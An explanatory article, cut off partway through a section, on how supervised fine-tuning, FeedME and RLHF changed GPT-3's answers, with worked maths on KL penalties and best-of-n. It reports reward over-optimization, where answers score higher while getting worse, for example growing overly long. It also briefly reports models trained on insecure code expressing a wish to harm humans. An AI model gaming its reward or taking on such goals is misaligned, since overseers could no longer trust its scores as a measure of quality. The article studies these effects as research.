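# Why chat-tuned GPT-3 models can give better answers than their base models

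## The GPT-3 family and the two kinds of training

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI trained it to continue text, so when given the start of a web page, a story or a list, it produces something likely to come next. From 2021 the company also offered versions with further training, which respond to a request instead of continuing it, and in November 2022 it released a descendant of these with a chat interface as ChatGPT. People who compare the outputs usually prefer those from the versions with further training. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It is not obvious how so little training can change the answers so much, or why it also makes the models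 worse at some things.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on pieces of text called tokens, which are often whole short words or fragments of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, 175 billion in the largest GPT-3) so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no other training is called a base model.

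To generate text, a program picks one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, runs the model again, and repeats this until it reaches a limit. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) describes how OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which outside programs use its models, worked this way. The rules for picking tokens are called the decoding settings. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a program at temperature 1 draws from them using those probabilities. At temperature 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, so in this example it draws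 only from the top two. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

A prompt is the text a user supplies. A zero-shot prompt only states the task, such as "Write a story about a wise frog". A few-shot prompt gives worked examples, such as two finished frog stories, and then leaves room for a third. Examples help a base model a great deal because they make the wanted answer a natural continuation of the text. Even small cues can matter. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original GPT-3 often stopped giving any usable answer when the word "Answer" was removed from the end of the study's zero-shot prompts.

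### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is more next-token training, on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. When the prompts are instructions, it is also called instruction tuning. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, the training objective is the same as in pretraining but the data is different, and developers usually train the model to predict only the responses, not the prompts. Given the chapter's example prompt, "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as in a quiz, while an instruction-tuned model answers "Paris". The best-known case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors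 to write demonstrations of good responses, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts, going over the data 16 times.

Preference tuning works from judgements about which responses are better, so nobody has to write the ideal one. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Ouyang and colleagues' version, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on these rankings to score responses. Then the SFT model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the model's probabilities towards high-scoring text. A KL penalty, which reduced the score as those probabilities moved away from the SFT model's, limited how far training could exploit flaws in the reward model. The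 final version also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because RLHF alone had lowered performance on some standard tests, a loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax".

A tuned model is one that has had SFT, preference tuning or both, and a chat-tuned model is one tuned for dialogue. A base model and a tuned model made from it form a matched pair. OpenAI's catalogue contains fewer matched pairs than one would expect from its model names.

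### From davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo

OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes called ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The largest, davinci, has 175 billion parameters and is the base model most people mean by "GPT-3". Its training text went up to October 2019, according to dao-ai's *模型*, a third-party Chinese translation of OpenAI's model list from early 2023.

The first instruction-following version on the API was davinci-instruct-beta. OpenAI dates its earliest InstructGPT deployment to January 2021, and Ouyang and colleagues describe those early versions as trained only on demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) left the "Instruct Series" out of its experiments because OpenAI had published only a short description of it on its website, and because at least two models had appeared in the series while the paper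 was being written. OpenAI then made text-davinci-001, also from davinci, with a method it called FeedME, which adds highly rated model outputs to the human demonstrations. In January 2022, the InstructGPT models became the API's default.

The models described so far all derive from one base model. In 2022 OpenAI released code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code. OpenAI offered it for completing code, but it was also the base of a new family, GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 further with FeedME to produce text-davinci-002. It released text-davinci-003 in November 2022, which Ye and colleagues describe as an improved text-davinci-002 trained with PPO against a reward model. The name GPT-3.5 became public only in late 2022, when OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers, so for months people had used text-davinci-002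 believing it was a tuned GPT-3.

ChatGPT appeared the same November. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from "a model in the GPT‑3.5 series" that finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with the help of model-written suggestions. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue, and used the mixture for SFT. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reward modelling and PPO. AIwire (2022) identified the starting model as text-davinci-003, which is more specific than OpenAI's description.

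The API version, gpt-3.5-turbo, followed in March 2023 at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price. Ye and colleagues describe it as text-davinci-003 optimized for chat. But dao-ai, a translated copy of a web page, lists September 2021 as the end of gpt-3.5-turbo's training data, and June 2021 for code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. This is weak evidence, but if the dates are right, OpenAI probably changed more than the chat tuning.

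The last member of the family, davinci-002, is a base model that OpenAI released in August 2023 to replace curie and davinci. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes it as not trained to follow instructions. It is a different model from the 2020 davinci. OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, nearly two years after davinci's, and Microsoft's *davinci-002* page calls it "a smaller, faster model". Its price of $2 per million tokens, compared with $20 for davinci, also suggests that it is smaller. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats it as a relatively "clean" base model, because the training data of newer ones such as Llama may contain the output of other language models.

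Model names in the older literature can be confusing because papers use the same name for different models. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* uses "davinci-002" and "davinci-003" for the tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) uses "davinci-002" for the base model of 2023 and "davinci-001" for the original GPT-3, which is a different model from text-davinci-001.

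| Model | Year | Built from | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | (GPT-3 base model) | none |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 2021 | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | by 2022 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | descendant of GPT-3, with text and code | none (base of GPT-3.5) |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 2022 | text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |
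| ChatGPT (original) | 2022 | a GPT-3.5 model, not named | SFT on dialogue, then PPO |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2023 | not disclosed in detail | tuned for chat |
| davinci-002 | 2023 | not disclosed | none |

### FeedME and the name InstructGPT

FeedME stands for "Feedback Made Easy". Contractors rated model outputs for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7. OpenAI combined the outputs that scored 7 with the human-written demonstrations and ran supervised fine-tuning on both. The training is otherwise ordinary, with human preferences used only to choose the examples.

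PPO uses the whole range of scores, so if one mediocre response scores slightly above another, training pushes the model towards the better one. FeedME discards every response below the top mark, so a response rated 6 has no more influence than one rated 1. FeedME's examples also stay fixed during training, whereas under PPO the model keeps producing new responses and training on their scores. This can lead it to produce kinds of text that no contractor wrote or rated.

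For most of 2022, people outside OpenAI did not know about the distinction. The InstructGPT paper describes RLHF, and OpenAI's announcement in January presented InstructGPT as an RLHF model. A footnote added that the models on the API were "updated versions" made with a "similar but slightly different training method", but few readers seem to have noticed it. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its writer's earlier claim that odd behaviours in text-davinci-002 were "due to RLHF". The writer had told dozens of people this over several months, and none objected, before learning that the model had not been trained with RLHF as the paper describes it. OpenAI then confirmed in its model index that it had used FeedME for text-davinci-002 and PPO for text-davinci-003.

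So "InstructGPT" covers at least three training methods: demonstrations alone in the early API models, FeedME in text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and PPO with a reward model in the paper and in text-davinci-003. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, its list of retired models, puts all three text-davinci models under the heading "InstructGPT models". The paper's well-known human ratings are for the PPO models, so they may not apply to the models API customers were using when the paper came out.

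Reinforcement learning may also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. A comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the InstructGPT project, as saying that the samples rated 7 out of 7 came from "A mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. Leike did not specify how those earlier models were trained, but if some had gone through RLHF, FeedME would have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate their habits.

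### What OpenAI kept to itself, and which models still run

OpenAI has never published the size of gpt-3.5-turbo or a description of its training data. To explain the model's weaker results on a few tasks, Ye and colleagues suggest that it may be smaller than text-davinci-003. They could not find out how GPT-3.5's pretraining differed from GPT-3's, or which tasks OpenAI had included in the fine-tuning data. Not knowing the tasks makes it harder to study what tuning does. If a tuned model does well on reading comprehension, the tuning may have made it better at following instructions in general, or the fine-tuning data may have contained a lot of reading comprehension.

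Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that many scientific inferences from language models depend on assumptions that researchers can currently check only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI never released the parameters of any model in the table.

Researchers also can't run new tests on these models through OpenAI's API. The company shut down davinci and text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 on 4 January 2024. Its records list two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. It scheduled davinci-002 to close on 28 September 2026 and gpt-3.5-turbo on 23 October 2026. By mid-November, neither was on its list of upcoming shutdowns, so both are almost certainly gone from the standard API. OpenAI says on the same page that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Microsoft retired davinci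 from its Azure cloud service in June 2024 and davinci-002 in January 2025. ChatGPT still exists, but it runs on much later models. Researchers can still study the original family through published results and saved outputs, but new experiments have to use matched pairs of models from other developers.

### Why davinci against ChatGPT is not a test of tuning

If ChatGPT gave a better answer than davinci in early 2023, chat tuning was not necessarily the reason, because ChatGPT was not built on davinci. It came from a GPT-3.5 model, and AIwire reports that OpenAI described that series as trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. ChatGPT's base was therefore trained on about two more years of text and much more code than davinci, and it may also have been a different size. A better answer about an event in 2020 might have nothing to do with human feedback.

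Some comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of tuning. In the InstructGPT paper, GPT-3 and the tuned models share an architecture and a starting point, so models of the same size differ only in fine-tuning. Among the API models, davinci and text-davinci-001 form a matched pair, as do code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, although the tuning in both cases is FeedME. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes nearest to showing what PPO adds, provided little else changed between them, but OpenAI has not documented what changed. The models davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo may be another pair, since both have a September 2021 cutoff, but OpenAI has not said that they share a base.

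### Four things "better" can mean

Even with a perfectly matched pair of models, the result of a comparison depends on what is measured. One measure is likelihood, meaning the probability a model assigns to real text, or how typical its own output is of such text. Pretraining optimizes for this. By this measure, a question about Germany can be a very good continuation of a question about France, even if it is useless to the person asking.

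Most people who call ChatGPT's answers better mean that humans prefer them. Researchers measure this preference by asking judges to choose between two responses or to rate each one, as the InstructGPT contractors did on a scale of 1 to 7. One weakness, Ouyang and colleagues point out, is that the contractors had not written the prompts and so had to guess what the user wanted. Human preference can also improve while likelihood gets worse. During supervised fine-tuning, the InstructGPT models began to get worse at predicting held-out demonstrations after one pass through the data, but further passes kept improving their human ratings.

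An answer is correct if what it says is true, or if its code runs or its sum comes out right. Judges tend to prefer correct answers when they can recognize them, but they can't always, so a response can win a comparison by sounding plausible or looking thorough without being right. In the launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

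A single answer can't show how varied a model's answers are. A model asked twenty times for the opening line of a story may give widely different lines or nearly the same one each time, and a judge who reads only one line can't tell which. People can therefore come to prefer a model's answers even as those answers become less varied. Someone who wants one good reply may never notice, but a novelist looking for ideas would.

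## What each training objective rewards

A training objective is the quantity that a training algorithm raises or lowers. GPT-3's pretraining objective did not measure whether the text would help anyone, which is why Ouyang and colleagues call it "misaligned". The mathematics of each objective shows what a model would do if training succeeded completely, and plausibly explains how a short second round of training could change the answers so much.

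### Next-token prediction

For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the pretraining loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and p_θ for the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token that it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over a huge body of text.

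Now imagine an instruction that appears many times in that text. Suppose that 60% of the time more instructions follow, because the page is a list of exercises. A casual forum reply follows 30% of the time, and an expert answer only 10% of the time. If q(c) is the share of each kind of continuation c in the text, and p(c) is the probability the model gives it, the average loss is

−Σ q(c) log p(c) = H(q) + D_KL(q‖p)

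The first term, H(q), is the entropy of q. It depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(c) log(q(c)/p(c)), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the text. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model copies the 60/30/10 split exactly.

In this example, a model that matches the split has an average loss of 0.90. A model that puts 90% on the expert answer and 5% on each of the others has a loss of 2.71, three times as high. Most users would much prefer the second model's output, but pretraining would push it back towards the first. At temperature 1, a perfectly pretrained model would give the expert answer one time in ten.

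The model learns a distribution of possible continuations, including rare and excellent ones, and each output is one sample from it, drawn under particular decoding settings. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the common description of a model's output as an average of everything on the internet. Most long prompts are new, so the model has to generalize from similar text and can only approximate the real distribution.

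Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. It responded with three more story prompts in French, about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. This is quite good as prediction, since the output keeps the language, the format and even the theme. InstructGPT instead began the story, with a lost and exhausted frog looking for a way to reach ancient Greece.

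The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, so it is little evidence of how often GPT-3 fails. But they did not pick among the outputs, and they give a rough frequency for another example. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from a quiz. They note that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, which is what one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over several kinds of document.

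### How a cue or a demonstration shifts the odds

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probabilities of competing explanations. Here the explanations are kinds of document, and the prompt is the evidence:

P(kind | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | kind) · P(kind)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 100%.

After the same bare instruction, the model gives a 60% probability to a list of exercises, 30% to a forum reply and 10% to an expert answer. Suppose the user adds "Answer:", which follows the instruction in 5% of exercise lists, 10% of forum threads and 60% of pages with expert answers. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06, which rescale to 25%, 25% and 50%. Adding the word makes the expert answer five times as likely without changing the model's parameters. This may be why the original GPT-3 did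 so badly in Ye and colleagues' tests when they removed "Answer" from the end of the prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning makes a similar shift permanent. Its loss is the same sum, taken over the tokens of the response y to a prompt x:

L_SFT(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

By the same argument, the optimum reproduces the distribution of responses that the demonstrators would write, along with their habits and mistakes.

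A demonstration can also count as evidence in the Bayesian example. Suppose its wording is 4 times as probable in a forum reply, and 20 times as probable in an expert answer, as in a list of exercises. After one demonstration, the weights on exercises, forum reply and expert answer move from 60/30/10 to about 16/32/53. After two, they are about 1/11/88, and the user gets an expert answer most of the time from the instruction alone.

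Real training changes the parameters in many small steps rather than applying Bayes' rule like this, and it needs far more than two examples. But the calculation shows why tuning can take little compute compared with pretraining. If the model can already write expert answers, tuning only has to make them more likely, which is easier than teaching the model to write them. Making the base model's expert answers more likely won't correct any errors in them, though.

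The RLHF Book includes a small exercise that shows this shift. Readers fine-tune an OLMo 2 base model with about a billion parameters on No Robots, a set of instructions and responses. At the start, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops. It learns to stop because each example ends with a token that marks the end of the response.

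With every message, chat models also get a strong cue from the chat template, the fixed format that wraps each conversation. The template marks who wrote each message and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. This marker does the same job as "Answer:" in the example, but it is much more reliable because developers fine-tune the model on many conversations in exactly this format.

### Tuning as the selection of a character

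Some researchers describe this reweighting in terms of characters instead of documents. Pretraining text contains the words of many real and fictional people, and predicting those words well requires some model of what each person would say next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, argues that tuning mostly selects and refines one such character, called the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the tuned model answers.

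They call the strictest version of this idea "fine-tuning = conditioning". Each training example shifts weight among hypotheses about the writer, toward those that predicted the example, as in the calculation with two demonstrations. Their example is computer code. Base models have seen a lot of good and bad code and can write good code, but they often don't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation.

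Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models then also expressed a desire to harm humans. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, this broader effect disappeared, although the code was the same. This is easier to explain if training changes the model's estimate of who is writing than if the model only learned a rule about code. Someone who inserts security holes unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who does it on request may just be cooperative.

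The character also seems to depend on the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned Anthropic model, the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. The model continued the text as part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong. In one test, they wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. They then had the model continue the user's text, where the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. When heads meant the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so tuning had changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's. Other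 studies they cite found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one case, exist only in the tuned model.

All this evidence comes from models much newer than GPT-3. The theory is also easy to fit to results after the fact, since almost any improvement can be described as a more helpful character. Lin points out that SFT and RLHF change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Tuning that "selects a character" can therefore affect both, and isn't a separate layer that could be removed.

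### Small errors in long answers

A model that has begun the right kind of answer can still make a mistake partway through. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of being bad, such as a wrong name or a word that can't be continued sensibly. The probability that a 200-token answer contains no bad tokens is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the chance per token falls to 0.1%, that probability rises to about 82%.

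This difference barely changes the next-token loss. Giving the right tokens 99% of the probability instead of 99.9% raises the loss by only about 0.009 per token. But a reader judges the whole answer, and would notice if a model spoiled 87% of its answers instead of 18%. Lower temperatures and top-p sampling can remove many of these unlikely tokens without any training.

The errors probably aren't independent in real models. During next-token training, the text before each prediction comes from the training data, but in use it includes the model's own output, so a bad token becomes part of the context for everything after it. By the reasoning above, a passage containing a blunder is evidence of a careless writer, which makes further blunders more likely. A training method that scores complete responses written by the model can penalize these accumulated errors directly.

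### Scoring whole answers

The reward model in RLHF provides such a score. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs with the loss

loss(θ) = −(1/(K choose 2)) · E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

r_θ(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, y_w is the response the contractor preferred, and y_l is the other one. E is the average over the comparisons. K is the number of responses the contractor ranked, and "K choose 2" is the number of pairs they form, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Dividing by the number of pairs stops prompts with more responses from dominating. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the contractor prefers each response. If one score is higher by 2, the model predicts an 88% chance that the contractor prefers that response.

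The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of them would leave it unchanged. The researchers shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, partly because training one with 175 billion was less stable.

This objective doesn't consider how common a response is. A list of further story prompts may be a very likely continuation of the request for a frog story, but it gets a low score if contractors dislike such lists. The score only estimates the contractors' preferences. Reward models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time for contractors whose rankings were left out of training. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there wasn't much room to do better.

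The reward model can also learn preferences that don't serve the user well. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, so the contractors may have favoured hedged answers.

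The last stage of training used the reward model in a larger objective. For the version called PPO-ptx, which is what the paper usually means by InstructGPT, the algorithm maximized

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_φ(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_φ(x)]

Here φ is the parameters of the model being trained, and π_φ(y|x) is the probability it gives to the whole response y. The first average is over customers' prompts and the model's responses, and the second is over passages from GPT-3's original training text.

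r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score. The term with β is the KL penalty, and π_SFT is the SFT model. β is 0.02, so a response 100 times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's responses is the KL divergence between the trained model and the SFT model.

The γ term is ordinary next-token training, with a weight of 27.8. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, in which the model wrote a response and received a score. Setting γ to 0 gives the version called plain PPO. When the researchers strengthened the KL penalty by raising β instead of using the γ term, reward fell significantly, and performance on two reading-comprehension tests never fully recovered. One likely reason is that the penalty only applies to responses to customers' prompts, while the γ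 term covers a much wider range of text.

### What the KL penalty does to the probabilities

Without the penalty or the pretraining term, the best strategy would be to give all the probability to the highest-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability given to the second-best response lowers the average reward.

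The penalty changes the solution. For a single prompt x, leaving out the pretraining term and writing π_ref for the reference model, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Taking −β outside the sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The bottom of this fraction isn't a probability distribution yet, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Call its total Z(x), and divide by it to define

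π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = −β D_KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x)

The last term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. So the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The same derivation appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and, more recently, in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026).

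Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible answers, a good one with probability 0.1 and reward 2, and a bad one with probability 0.9 and reward 0. With β at 0.5, the good answer's weight is 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.46, and the bad answer's weight stays at 0.9. The good answer ends up with a probability of 5.46/6.36, or about 0.86. It doesn't reach 1 because raising it further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. The objective is about 0.92 at the optimum and 0.85 for a model that always gives the good answer.

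Korbak and colleagues explain that this formula is Bayes' rule again, with the reference model supplying the starting probabilities and the exponential of the reward acting as the evidence. They argue that RLHF's success depends more on matching a target distribution than on maximizing reward, since reward maximization alone degrades a model's text while other methods of matching a target work well. SFT also matches a target, but it measures the divergence in the other direction. It heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to anything the demonstrators wrote, while KL-penalized RL does so for producing text that is unlikely under the target. A model that can't match its target exactly therefore tends to spread out its probability under SFT and concentrate it under RL.

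At the optimum, two answers with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other, so in principle the penalty preserves variety among equally good answers. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and ignoring the pretraining term, a reward difference of 0.1 would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by e⁵, or about 148. Yet according to the reward model's formula, contractors would choose that answer only 52.5% of the time. Training to the optimum would therefore have turned a barely noticeable preference into a near certainty. The real models may have stopped far short of that, since training ended after 256,000 episodes.

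### Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the language model at all. The program generates n responses, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If each sample has a probability p of being good, and the reward model always recognizes a good one, the chance of returning a good answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 and n at 10, this is about 0.65. Matching the 0.86 from the KL-penalized optimum would take 19 samples. The table compares the methods using the same rewards of 2 and 0, and adds a case where the good answer starts much rarer.

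| Method | Good answer starts at 0.1 | Good answer starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from the reference model | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Best of 10 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Unless the penalty is very weak, the result depends heavily on how often the reference model already gives the good answer. This is another reason to think that pretraining determines much of what tuning can achieve. The formula also leaves out a difficulty RL has with very rare answers, which is that the model has to produce a good answer during training before it can be rewarded for it.

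Best-of-n also takes more compute to run, since it generates n answers to each prompt while a tuned model needs only one. But it is useful for research because it doesn't change the model's parameters, so if best-of-10 gives much better answers than a single sample, the model could already write them.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

These calculations assume that the reward is correct. Since a reward model is only an estimate, a training algorithm can find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call over-optimization. Measuring this with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward.

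This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back 10% for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then took GPT-3 models that had been through SFT and optimized them against each proxy, using either RL or best-of-n. As optimization continued, the gold model's score rose and then fell, even when the proxy's score was still rising.

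If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward R followed these formulas closely:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b, which Gao and colleagues call α and β, depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully for n up to 60,000. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly, from about 6 to about 10 as n rises from 1,000 to 60,000.

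Proxies were more robust if they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters didn't make over-optimization noticeably worse, although the larger model gained less from optimization.

Gao and colleagues discuss two reasons the proxy's score can rise more than the true reward. The first is noise. If the score is the true reward plus a random error, choosing high scores partly means choosing answers whose errors happen to raise the score. When the true reward and the error vary equally, only about half of any rise in the score is real. This simple kind of noise would slow the improvement but could not make the answers worse. Answers get worse only if the proxy also scores text wrongly when it is unlike the training data, which is the second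 reason. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to favour length, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues mention that they had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would prefer short ones.

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had about the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting model, it increased the proxy's score but not the gold reward. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also concludes that, in practice, using an explicit penalty often differs little from stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

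The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and trains the model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with methods of this kind. Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward.

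In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) connect over-optimization to the amount of preference data. They prove that if rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than σ√(2K) on average at a KL divergence of K. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found it natural to measure distance by the square root of the KL divergence. The gain also can't grow faster than roughly the square root of log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons.

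They tested the second result with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold reward closely followed √log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows by only about 40%. If human preferences behave similarly, the early comparisons bring most of the benefit, which would help explain why InstructGPT needed so few by the standards of pretraining.

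Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges, and they acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. In real RLHF, that gap adds to the error.

### What the formulas leave open

The shares of 60%, 30% and 10% are invented, and the real ones can't be derived from theory. They would differ from prompt to prompt, and for some prompts GPT-3 may already have given most of its probability to a good answer. Similarly, the formula for π* describes the result of perfect training, and a real model might have moved most of the way toward that result or hardly at all.

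Only experiments can also show how much each training stage matters. Contrary to its expectations, a team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as RL. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families. No one could have predicted the result from the formulas here, because they don't show how much SFT changes the model before RL begins.

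Several of these mechanisms could explain why people prefer InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's. The model may have attempted the task instead of continuing a list, avoided a bad token halfway through, or learned a style that contractors like. Each would raise its ratings, but only the first two would necessarily make the answer more useful.

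## Human ratings of GPT-3 and InstructGPT

The most direct evidence that people prefer the tuned models comes from OpenAI's own 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT. Contractors compared GPT-3's outputs with those of models that differed from it only in their fine-tuning, and they preferred the tuned models by a wide margin. The results also show roughly how much each stage of tuning contributed.

### An earlier test on summaries

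OpenAI had already tried the method on a narrower task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They began with SFT on summaries that the posters had written, then applied RLHF using about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries.

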